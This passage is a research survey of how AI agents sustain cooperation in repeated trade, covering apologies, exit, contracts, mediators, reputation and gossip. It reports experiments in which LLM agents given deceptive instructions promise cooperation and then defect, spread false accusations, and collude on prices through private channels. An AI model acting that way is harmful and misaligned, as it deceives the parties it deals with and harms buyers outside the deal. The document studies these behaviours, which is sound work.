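GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their partners often didn't. Compensation may have helped Gemini. Its partner cooperated in all eight cases where Gemini paid compensation, but in only 4 of the 22 where it apologised without paying. Claude's results were the opposite. Mutual cooperation followed 3 of its 14 apologies with compensation and 9 of its 16 without. The agents chose whether to pay, so neither comparison shows what effect the payment had.

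Mistral is the clearest counterexample to the idea that costly apologies are reliable. It paid every time, yet defected on its next move 40% of the time, and its partner defected in all but one case. The evolutionary models assume that players who gain from fake apologies multiply and those who lose disappear, but Mistral's training did not necessarily work that way. The cost was also weak, because the transfer changed only the reported result of a finished round and did not affect later payoffs.

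Some of the mismatch between what agents said and what they did looks like confusion. Option A meant defecting, but Mistral and Claude sometimes recommended that both agents choose it and called this cooperation. In one message, Claude proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA" to reduce both agents' penalties, although this would have increased them. An agent trying to trick its partner would have recommended Option B and then chosen A. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not rule out deliberate persuasion, but it seems more likely that the agents misread the payoff table in these cases. Other agents did the opposite of what they proposed, such as a Claude agent that proposed Option B and then defected.

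Agents sometimes apologised when they had done nothing wrong. When the prompt described only the latest round, Mistral apologised in all 30 scenarios in which its partner had exploited it, and both agents then defected every time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting themselves and rarely otherwise. A trading partner could therefore treat an apology from either of them as at least an acknowledgment of fault, but could not tell from Mistral's apology which agent was at fault.

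Repair depends as much on the victim's response as on the offender's. A mill that apologises, pays compensation and ships good flour will still fail to repair the trade if the bakery's agent retaliates. In the scenarios with optional compensation, agents that had just been exploited defected in 59 of 60 cases with Mistral, 39 with Gemini, 28 with Claude and 2 with GPT-5.5.

### When messages help agents recover

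*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested messages in games that did continue. Pairs of agents running on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, played 30 rounds with the flour payoffs. Software reversed each agent's chosen move 10% of the time. In half the games, the agents could also send each other one short message a round. Private instructions made each agent neutral (concerned only with its own payoff), benevolent or deceptive.

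After a round of mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them, so even with messages they usually kept defecting. In one game without messages, two neutral agents fell into alternating retaliation and were defecting permanently by about round 20. In a game with messages, after two rounds of mutual defection, one agent wrote that it hoped they could "both cooperate moving forward", and they returned to cooperation in the next round.

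Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the improvement to honest signalling. After promising to cooperate, neutral agents chose to defect about 1% of the time and deceptive agents 83%. With 10% of choices reversed by accident, an apparent defection after such a promise was accidental about 92% of the time for neutral agents and about 2% for deceptive ones. A partner can therefore safely forgive a neutral agent but not a deceptive one, provided it can tell which it is facing. The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it, because honesty was not varied separately from the agents' other instructions.

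In 89% of the rounds where they defected, deceptive agents sent messages promising to cooperate. This worked badly in the two-player game because their partners stopped cooperating. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate an evolving population, deceptive agents died out if messages were allowed.

Lying was much more profitable in a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stopped apples from growing. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round when agents couldn't send messages and 7.13 when they could. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents couldn't withhold the benefits of cleaning from the liar alone, because if they had stopped cleaning, everyone's harvest would have fallen.

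## Leaving a partner and replacing one

An agent can also leave a dishonest partner, but a dishonest agent can use the same option to escape punishment. Suppose a mill always ships the cheap blend. At δ = 0.9, a bakery that can't change supplier can do no better than defect in return and expect 10, while a bakery that finds an honest mill can expect 30. But if the dishonest mill ships the blend to a different bakery every Monday and each one pays in full, the mill can expect 50, and no bakery gets a chance to retaliate.

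### Making newcomers wait

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) analyses a large population in which either partner can end a pairing after any round. Both then get random new partners who know nothing about their past. There is no equilibrium in which every new pair cooperates from the first round, because a player that always defected and left would earn the temptation payoff, T, every round. Grim trigger and tit for tat both open with cooperation, so a population that plays only these strategies is not in equilibrium.

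Cooperation can survive if a new relationship is worth less than an established one. In the simplest version, every new pair defects for k rounds before it starts cooperating, and each player leaves if the other departs from this pattern. Suppose a mill has reached the cooperative stage, cheats its bakery and moves on. It gains T − R immediately. In each of the next k weeks, it earns P with a new bakery when it could have earned R with the old one. Honesty pays if the gain is no larger than this loss:

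T − R ≤ δ(R − P) + δ²(R − P) + … + δ^k(R − P) = δ(R − P)(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

In the flour trade, T − R and R − P are both 2. At δ = 0.9, a cheat loses 1.8 by waiting one week, which is too little to deter cheating, and 3.4 by waiting two weeks, which is enough. The table compares an honest mill with one that repeatedly waits, cheats on the first cooperative delivery and leaves.

| Weeks of waiting (k) | Minimum δ for honesty | Honest mill expects at δ = 0.9 | Hit-and-run mill expects at δ = 0.9 |
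|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None is enough | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | None is enough | 28 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 26.2 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 24.6 | 18.5 |

As the wait with new partners gets longer, the minimum δ falls towards 0.5, the grim-trigger threshold, because an endless wait would hurt a cheater as much as endless punishment by the old partner.

Economists call the wait a trust-building period, even though both partners defect for weeks. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) explain in *Repeated games with partner choice* that partners build trust by deciding to stay. Two businesses would do better to begin with small orders. Under the three-step plan described earlier (10%, 40%, then full orders), a new relationship is worth 25.7 and an established one 30, so a mill that cheats on a full order gains 2 and loses 0.9 × 4.3, or about 3.9. Honest partners earn slightly less under this plan than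 if they began with two weeks of mutual defection, but the plan limits what they lose to a cheat.

Any two honest agents would gain by skipping the wait before they start cooperating, but if every pair skipped it, agents could again gain by cheating a partner and leaving for a new one. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider newcomers that recognise each other by a special message and agree on a shorter wait. Under a slightly stricter test of stability, these messages can shorten the wait only to the minimum that still deters cheating.

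Some players can safely cooperate with a new partner immediately if others wait. In one of the paper's examples, a player gets 55 from mutual cooperation, 60 from defecting against a cooperator and 0 from mutual defection. In a stable mixture, nearly nine in ten of the players looking for a partner cooperate immediately, and the rest defect in the first round. Pairs of the same kind stay together and mixed pairs split up. Players average about 54 a round, compared with about 50 if everybody waited one round. The risk that the next partner will defect is enough to keep players from leaving a good one.

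### Out for tat

An agent can also make leaving its only punishment. The strategy "out for tat" always cooperates, stays with a partner that cooperates, and leaves one that defects. Researchers call this conditional dissociation. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) tested it in simulated populations of 400 players. Each player either always cooperated or always defected, and had a rule for when to leave. New players usually copied strategies that earned more, with occasional random changes. A player earned 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperated, 1 when both defected, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

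Cooperation almost disappeared when players lived for fewer than about 9 rounds on average, and the population became largely cooperative from any starting point when they lived for more than about 38. Between those values, the population could settle into either state. At an average life of 20 rounds, 68% of pairs were cooperating during the cooperative periods, and out for tat was the main strategy behind this cooperation.

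The strategy works because cooperators rarely need a new partner. If cooperative pairs last ten weeks on average, the study's formulas applied to the flour payoffs give a stable mixture in which 76% of agents play out for tat and 24% defect. Defectors lose their partners every week, so they make up 60% of the agents looking for one. A defector therefore earns 5 from 40% of its new partners and 1 from the rest, an average of 2.6 a week, which is also what cooperators earn. This equilibrium requires cooperative pairs to last about six weeks on average, while grim trigger between partners that can't leave requires only two.

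So the threat depends on the supply of new partners. If enough honest newcomers arrived to keep the pool at 80% cooperators, a cheat would average 4.2 a week, more than an honest trader can ever earn. This might happen in a market that many businesses are joining at once. Slow matching, by contrast, doesn't undermine cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues found that their conclusions held when players had to wait for a new partner, because defectors separate more often and so spend more time waiting.

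A weakness of the model is its short list of strategies. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge that a player that defects for one round and then cooperates could invade by replacing the constant defectors. Graser and colleagues allowed a far wider range of strategies, including retaliation and trust-building, in populations of 100. Cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, averaged over many combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. The figure depends on which combinations the average includes, but being able to leave did not reduce cooperation in any of them.

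Retaliation is the better punishment when cheats are rare, because it holds a cheat to low payoffs instead of releasing it to exploit someone else. When cheats are more common, leaving is better because it concentrates them in the pool, where they mostly meet each other. An earlier version of the paper, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), also compares the two punishments from the victim's side. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and δ is 0.8, leaving is better unless more than 91% of the available partners always defect, and above that level constant defection beats both punishments.

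### Can agents learn to exclude cheats?

These models give agents their strategies in advance. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents could learn on their own to leave a partner. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 200,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Each agent learned one policy for cooperating and another for connecting to its partner. They played only if both chose to connect, and otherwise earned nothing. Ostracism meant connecting after the partner had cooperated and disconnecting after it had defected.

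When both agents learned from scratch, they ended up defecting, however often they could disconnect. Fixing one agent's connection policy to ostracism didn't help, because that agent could still defect and soon did. When one agent always cooperated but could disconnect only every second round or never, its partner learned to exploit it. When it could disconnect every round, it learned to connect 63% of the time after its partner cooperated and 40% after its partner defected, and cooperation recovered from a temporary fall. When one agent played tit-for-tat, cooperation usually developed whether or not either agent could disconnect.

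Ueshima and colleagues conclude that ostracism reinforces cooperation that already exists but doesn't create it. This is partly because mutual defection gave each agent a payoff of 0, the same as being disconnected, so two defectors had nothing to lose from exclusion. There was also no third agent to switch to. The study used small neural networks trained only on this game, so it is more useful as history than for predicting how current agents will behave.

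Choosing a new partner also affects cooperation differently from being assigned one at random. *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024) describes earlier work in which learning agents that could pick their partners came to behave much like tit for tat. When partners were randomly reassigned instead, defection quickly took over. The agents that chose their partners had the large advantages of seeing everyone's past decisions and being able to pick a partner without its consent.

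*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on language models by repeating an experiment that had placed hundreds of people on a network. In each round, players made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all their neighbours. A player earned 7 from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. In some conditions the neighbours stayed the same, and in others the researchers reshuffled them at random every round. The main simulations used a Llama 4 model, the one of nine open models that had come closest to the human results. The table shows average cooperation.

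| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 41% | 31% |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32% | 36% |

People cooperated less on both networks when their neighbours kept changing. The model cooperated less on the grid but more on the uneven network, so it did not respond consistently to whether its relationships would last. But the agents couldn't choose whom to drop. People who can choose tend to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, according to *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*. Giving current language models the same choice, and a realistic supply of new partners, would test the exit models better.

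### Telling the partner

In the exit models, when an agent leaves, its partner loses only their trade. Real partners may have work under way that depends on the departing agent. Around 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a theory of joint intentions that sets out what team members owe each other in this situation. Team members commit to pursuing a shared goal until they all believe, and know that the others believe, that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member that privately discovers one of these things may stop working towards the goal, but must then make sure that the others know.

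Suppose the mill and the bakery are developing a new loaf together, and the mill's agent learns that the grain it needs is no longer available. If the agent quietly drops the project, and the bakery spends 2 a week on test batches for five weeks before finding out, the bakery wastes 10. A message would have cost almost nothing. This suggests that an agent should have to refuse explicitly whenever its partner is still spending money or turning down other offers because it believes the plan stands.

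An agent that leaves a partner should say so, but it doesn't always have to warn the partner in advance. A bakery that is leaving a dishonest mill should say that the trade is over, but two weeks' notice would give the mill two more chances to cheat. The theory's standard is also too strict for real networks, where messages and acknowledgements can go missing, so neither agent can ever be completely sure that both know the partnership is over. An agent can instead repeat its notice until it receives a reply. A crashed agent can't send notice, so its principal needs separate software that notifies partners when the agent stops running.

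### A price for withdrawing

The theory of joint intentions describes committed teammates, but it gives a self-interested agent little reason to comply. In the 1990s, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts for self-interested agents. Either side can withdraw by paying a penalty set in advance in the contract, which can differ for each side.

Suppose next month's flour contract is worth 12 to the mill and 12 to the bakery. A rival buyer then makes the mill an offer. If the mill withdraws, the bakery has to buy flour at short notice and makes only 7, which is 5 less. The table shows what the mill does under three penalties and the two firms' combined profit.

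| Value of the rival offer to the mill | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Leaves, 22 | Stays, 24 | Stays, 24 |
| 20 | Leaves, 27 | Leaves, 27 | Stays, 24 |

A penalty of 5 works best because it equals the bakery's loss, so the mill leaves only if it gains more than the bakery loses. If the mill takes the offer of 20, it keeps 15 after paying the penalty, and the bakery still ends up with 12. A contract that ruled out withdrawal would prevent the mill's net gain of 3.

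Each side would rather the other withdrew first. Suppose the mill has an offer worth 18 and suspects that the bakery also wants to leave. If the mill withdraws, it gets 13. If it waits and the bakery withdraws, it gets 18 plus the bakery's penalty of 5, or 23. If it waits and the bakery stays, it gets 12. Waiting is therefore better if the bakery is more than 1 in 11 likely to withdraw, so two agents that both want to leave may remain in the contract. Sandholm and Lesser analysed this kind of strategic waiting and showed that leveled commitments can still leave both sides better off than binding contracts, and can allow some deals that binding contracts would not.

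### Handing over unfinished work

An orderly departure usually includes a notice period so that the bakery can find another mill before its flour runs out. But notice creates a known last delivery, and reasoning backward from it leads both sides to defect. To prevent this, each side could leave a deposit with a third party until the final week's trade has passed inspection. Cheating on an honest partner gains 2, so any deposit above 2 makes honesty the better choice in the last week if the inspection is reliable.

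The departing agent should also pass on its open orders, unpaid invoices, delivery log and any promises it has made. Its successor needs to know about unwritten agreements too. If the two agents had agreed that "grade one" allowed slightly more moisture in winter, a successor that reads only the written contract will reject good flour. It is also safer to keep the old agent responsible for each order until its successor has accepted that specific order. If the old agent stops when it sends the file and the new one starts only after reading it, an order can be missed in between.

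Sometimes the mill stays and only its agent changes. A language-model agent's successor can read the whole record, which a new human employee could rarely do. But a different model may behave differently with the same record in front of it, so the old agent's honesty is weaker evidence about the new one. If the bakery treats the successor as a complete stranger and goes through two weeks of trust-building again, each side loses 3.8. A few smaller orders may be a reasonable compromise. When an agent moves to a new partner altogether, a reference may help. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* finds that the mere existence of a letter can shorten the trust-building period, even if nobody can verify what it says. (The next section covers reputations that follow an agent.)

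### Repair or leave?

After a breach, the bakery can leave now or give the mill one more week and leave if it cheats again. Let p be the chance that the mill will be honest from now on, V the value of restored trade and X the value of leaving. One more week is worth trying if

pV + (1 − p)(S + δX) ≥ X.

With the flour payoffs and δ = 0.9, V is 30 and S is 0, so p must be at least 0.1X/(30 − 0.9X). The value of leaving, X, depends on what replacement the bakery can find.

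| Bakery's alternative | Value of leaving (X) | Chance of honesty needed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| A poor substitute that earns 1.5 a week | 15 | 9% |
| New mills, of which 40% are honest | 20.7 | 18% |
| A certainly honest new mill, after a withdrawal penalty of 5 | 21.2 | 19% |
| A certainly honest new mill, with no penalty | 26.2 | 41% |

The last three rows include two weeks of trust-building with each new mill. The second also allows for the bakery having to try several mills before it finds an honest one.

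In the earlier example of a mill that might have turned hostile, the chance that it was honest fell to 36% after one bad load, so the bakery should stay in the first three cases and leave in the fourth. After two bad loads the chance was 3%, and the bakery should leave in every case. If the mill paid compensation that a hostile mill would rarely pay, the chance after one bad load rose to 85%, and the bakery should stay in every case. If another bad load would ruin the bread and cost 15, the figure in the last row rises from 41% to 82%.

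The bakery should count what it would lose by leaving, not what it has already spent on the relationship. If it has adapted its ovens to this mill's flour, X should include the cost of adapting them again, regardless of what the first conversion cost. The bakery can also raise X before anything goes wrong, for example by keeping a second mill on small orders. But this makes leaving after a single bad load more attractive, even when the load was an accident.

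## Contracts, mediators and reputation

The two agents handle forgiveness, repair and exit themselves, but an outside rule or service can also change the trade so that they do better by being honest than by cheating. Researchers call this a cooperation mechanism. It doesn't change the agents' goals, which matters to anyone running a market where other people's agents trade.

### Changing the incentives in the flour trade

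Suppose the bakery and the mill sign a contract under which an agent that cheats an honest partner pays that partner an amount t.

| | Mill honest | Mill cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery honest** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Bakery cheats** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If the partner is honest, honesty is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − t, so the payment t must be at least 2. If the partner cheats, honesty earns t instead of 1, so a payment of 1 is enough. The smallest payment that works in both cases is therefore 2, which equals the gain from cheating an honest partner. Any larger payment makes honesty strictly better whatever the partner does. The calculation covers a single week, so the result holds even for agents that will never trade again.

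A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it. Suppose a mediator tells two agents that it will cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what one agent earns.

| | Agent delegates | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner delegates** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Partner cooperates** | 5 | 3 | 5 |
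| **Partner defects** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns an agent less than defecting, and it earns more when the partner delegates too. The arrangement involves no payments, and the partner cannot cheat an agent that delegates. But delegating gains nothing if the partner defects, so it is still an equilibrium for both agents to ignore the mediator and defect.

A reputation record is useful when partners keep changing. Suppose the mill supplies a different bakery every week, and each bakery pays in full unless it knows that the mill has cheated before. If each new bakery sees the record with probability q, a mill that starts cheating earns 5 at once and an average of 5 − 4q a week afterwards. The mill does at least as well by staying honest when δq ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, this means at least 56% of later bakeries must see the record.

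Punishment makes records harder to interpret. A bakery that makes a false deduction against a known cheat has that deduction on its own record, and the next mill may mistake the bakery for a cheat. To avoid this, the record must also show whom the bakery was dealing with and what that partner had done earlier. Under a rule called standing, an agent loses its good reputation only by defecting on a partner who has a good reputation.

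### CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares contracts, mediators, reputation and plain repetition on the same models and games. The paper first proves that if some outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, each of the four mechanisms can sustain that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Honest dealing in the flour trade is such an outcome. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough probability that play continues, and the proof for reputation needs a record that includes the histories of a partner's partners.

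The proof also covers how the agents choose a contract or mediator. Every agent proposes the same good contract, votes only for that one, and defects if a different proposal wins, so no agent gains by proposing something else. Like the folk theorem, the result doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as one where everyone rejects the contract and defects.

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the four games from the Memory Curse study. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, told each agent to maximise its own points, and gave the moves neutral labels. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

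Under repetition, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents had a new partner every round. One version showed them their partner's recent rounds, and an extended version also showed the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. Under mediation and contracts, every agent drafted a proposal, the agents voted, and each agent then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

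In the next table, 0 is what agents earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate. The columns for single games show the published payoffs converted to that scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After successful models multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
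| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Li and Shirado had found that reasoning models cooperate less than non-reasoning ones, but here the non-reasoning models defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

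Contracts beat mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, the two did about equally well. A likely reason is that the public goods game has three players, and a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates can be blocked by any one of them. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. Repetition, which needs no outside enforcer, did best in the trust game.

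The ranking of the mechanisms reversed in a fifth game, the Stag Hunt, where agents gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator. Full cooperation gave a payoff of 5. Agents averaged 4.96 with the partner's own record, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts, compared with 3.67 with no mechanism. Contracts seem to have complicated the game unnecessarily for the weaker models, since GPT-4o and Qwen averaged about 3.5 with them.

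A high average can also hide an unequal split. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, which it could reach only by taking more than an equal share from its partners, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, though this varied widely between runs. A contract can move money towards whoever drafts it well, and some models accepted terms or made moves that left them worse off.

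### When successful models multiply

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which all six models start with equal shares of a population. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. With no mechanism, GPT-4o died out and the little cooperation there was went with it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population ended up cooperating almost completely. (Reputation has no figure because its results don't reduce to matches between fixed partners.)

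The averages for repetition and mediation were modest largely because some models used them badly, and those models' share of the population shrank. Early success poorly predicted final success. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen earned the second-most in the mixed population but the second-least in the final one.

This result is encouraging because it suggests that competition between agents need not destroy cooperation. But the simulation only changes the shares of six existing models, whereas a real market would also attract agents built to find a loophole in the contract.

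### Why reputation lagged

Repetition and the simpler reputation design both used an 80% chance of another round and three rounds of history. The main difference was that partners changed in the reputation design, and the average score fell from 0.587 to 0.321. People don't necessarily react this way. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to give more when the return would come from a third party than from the recipient.

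Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the final choice to whether to delegate, but under reputation an agent has to interpret a record of past moves. Consistent with this, when a model classified the agents' written reasoning, 58% of decisions under reputation showed uncertainty about other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism.

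The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent might therefore benefit from discarding a good record. Timing may explain part of the difference in cooperation, because partners without a history appear only in the first round, before any agent has defected.

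More information led to worse results. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the extended record from three rounds to two raised its score from 0.36 to 0.54, which resembles the Memory Curse. It is harder to explain why agents with the simpler record scored 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70% but 0.32 when it was 90%, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

Tewolde cautions that the ranking covers "specific implementations, not entire mechanism families". Under contracts and mediation, agents could propose and vote on a plan before playing. Under reputation, each agent had to interpret records alone, and agents had no way to agree that punishing a cheat was acceptable. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of agreeing on a plan first. A fairer test would let agents vote on a rule such as standing before they saw any records.

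### Gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another ICML paper, gives agents a way to share judgments as well as facts. In its game, a donor can give up 1 so that a recipient gains 5. The two then swap roles and get new partners, and no pair meets twice. After each round, the recipient sends the whole community a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

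A donor gives up c now and hopes to receive b in the next round, when it is a recipient. If later donors refuse to help anyone with a reported defection, helping is worthwhile when γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the weight on the next round's payoff. Here c/b is 0.2. The table shows how often agents cooperated in a game with no fixed end. Zhu and colleagues class the first four agents listed as reasoning models.

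| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning on) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning off) | 0% | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% |

Cooperation by an eighth model, Llama 4 Maverick, rose from 0% to 94% with gossip. DeepSeek with reasoning, o4-mini and Qwen responded to the incentives much as theory recommends, cooperating when a good reputation was worth having and defecting when it wasn't. GPT-4o mini cooperated even when theory recommended defecting. These results are further evidence that reasoning doesn't make agents short-sighted in general.

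To test the effect of false gossip, the researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, apparently because they checked public messages against their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 cut cooperation sharply unless the agents had been told what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then. This supports Tewolde's explanation, because a message such as "others should be wary" includes an interpretation that a list of moves lacks.

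The two papers' scores are not directly comparable. The donor game requires very little patience, and only one agent decides in each round. Every agent in a community also ran on the same model, whereas CoopEval mixed strong and weak models. Adding gossip to CoopEval's reputation games would show how much the messages contribute.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

Agents that run on the same model tend to choose alike, which might support cooperation even without a record, a contract or future dealings. Suppose the bakery and the mill both intend to be honest, and each believes that if it switched to cheating, the other would switch too with probability b. Switching would then earn an expected 5(1 − b) + b, or 5 − 4b, compared with 3 for honesty, so honesty is at least as good when b is 0.5 or more. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the same as for grim trigger, except that b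 replaces the probability of another week.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of a choice. Since the bakery's decision does not cause the mill's, causal decision theory recommends cheating no matter how similar the two are.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%, before they played a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time when similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher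 levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random.

However, most models accepted the similarity score uncritically. The researchers told five of them that it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which can't predict how a partner will behave. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded it, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A dishonest mill could exploit this by claiming to be 95% similar to the bakery.

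Letting the models judge similarity themselves didn't solve the problem. On a test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that scoring similarity by matching answers led to almost universal defection. When the models read each other's answers and explanations instead, they judged themselves much more alike and recovered 62% of the gains from cooperation.

Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores based on moral or personality tests, which recovered about 72%, just above mediation. But they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, CoopEval's figures are 77% for repetition, 83% for mediation and 84% for contracts, so similarity would rank fourth. The two studies also used different models.

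### What each mechanism takes for granted

In these experiments, software observed every move and carried out every payment. A real market would have to supply those services.

| Mechanism | What somebody must observe | Whom the agents must trust | How long an identity must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Each partner's moves | Nobody else | As long as the relationship |
| Contract | Who cheated | Whoever collects the payment | Until the payment arrives |
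| Mediation | Who delegated | The mediator | One round |
| Reputation or gossip | Past conduct | Whoever writes the record | Across the whole market |
| Similarity | How both agents decide | Whoever calculates the score | From the test to the trade |

A contract can work despite imperfect observation if the payment is larger. In the earlier example of flour that nobody could test, cheating raised the chance of a failed batch of bread from 10% to 70%. If the mill pays t for each failed batch, cheating raises its expected bill by 0.6t, so t must be at least about 3.3 to cancel the gain of 2. An honest mill then pays about 0.33 a week on average for failures it didn't cause, which the price of flour can cover. The payment goes to the bakery and replaces the weeks of mutual punishment, which would hurt both. But the bakery now profits from reporting a failure, so somebody independent has to inspect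 the bread.

Mediation needs no inspection if the mediator controls the action. This control is easy to arrange when the action is carried out in software, but hard when it is physical, such as loading a truck with flour. A mill could delegate the order to the mediator and still load the cheap blend, despite the mediator's decision to cooperate.

Identity is the weak point of reputation because, as Anthropic's researchers point out, an owner can copy or repurpose an agent at will. If a cheat can get a clean name for a fee f, it can cheat every week and earn 5 − f each time, so the fee must be at least 2 to make honesty the better choice. Copying also makes it unclear whether ten copies of a mill's agent share one record, and a mill could replace its model with a worse one and keep the good name. Attaching the record to the mill would help with both problems, because a business with a building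 and a bank account can't easily start again under a new identity.

### The same mechanisms can sustain a cartel

Whatever sustains cooperation can also sustain a cartel. Suppose two mills sell to the same bakeries, and each can charge a high price or undercut the other. If charging the high price counts as cooperating and the payoffs are the same as before, this is the flour game again, except that the bakeries, which aren't players, pay the high price. A contract that fined the undercutter 2 would keep the price high, and so would a mediator or enough patience on the mills' part.

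Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents that sold in competition with each other. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

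The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The penny matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under full competition. Telling the two apart depends on how high the price was, and Anthropic doesn't give a figure.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured prices. Their sellers were built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and could not talk to each other.

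| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on rival prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Patience and the ability to see a partner's moves supported high prices here, just as they support honest trade. Keppo and colleagues conclude that regulators could weaken collusion by restricting data-sharing and encouraging sellers to use different algorithms. Using models of different sizes didn't weaken collusion, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding one competitor isn't always enough to weaken it either, as the jump to 36% with three sellers shows.

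Sellers may harm buyers even when they don't deal with each other as rivals. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

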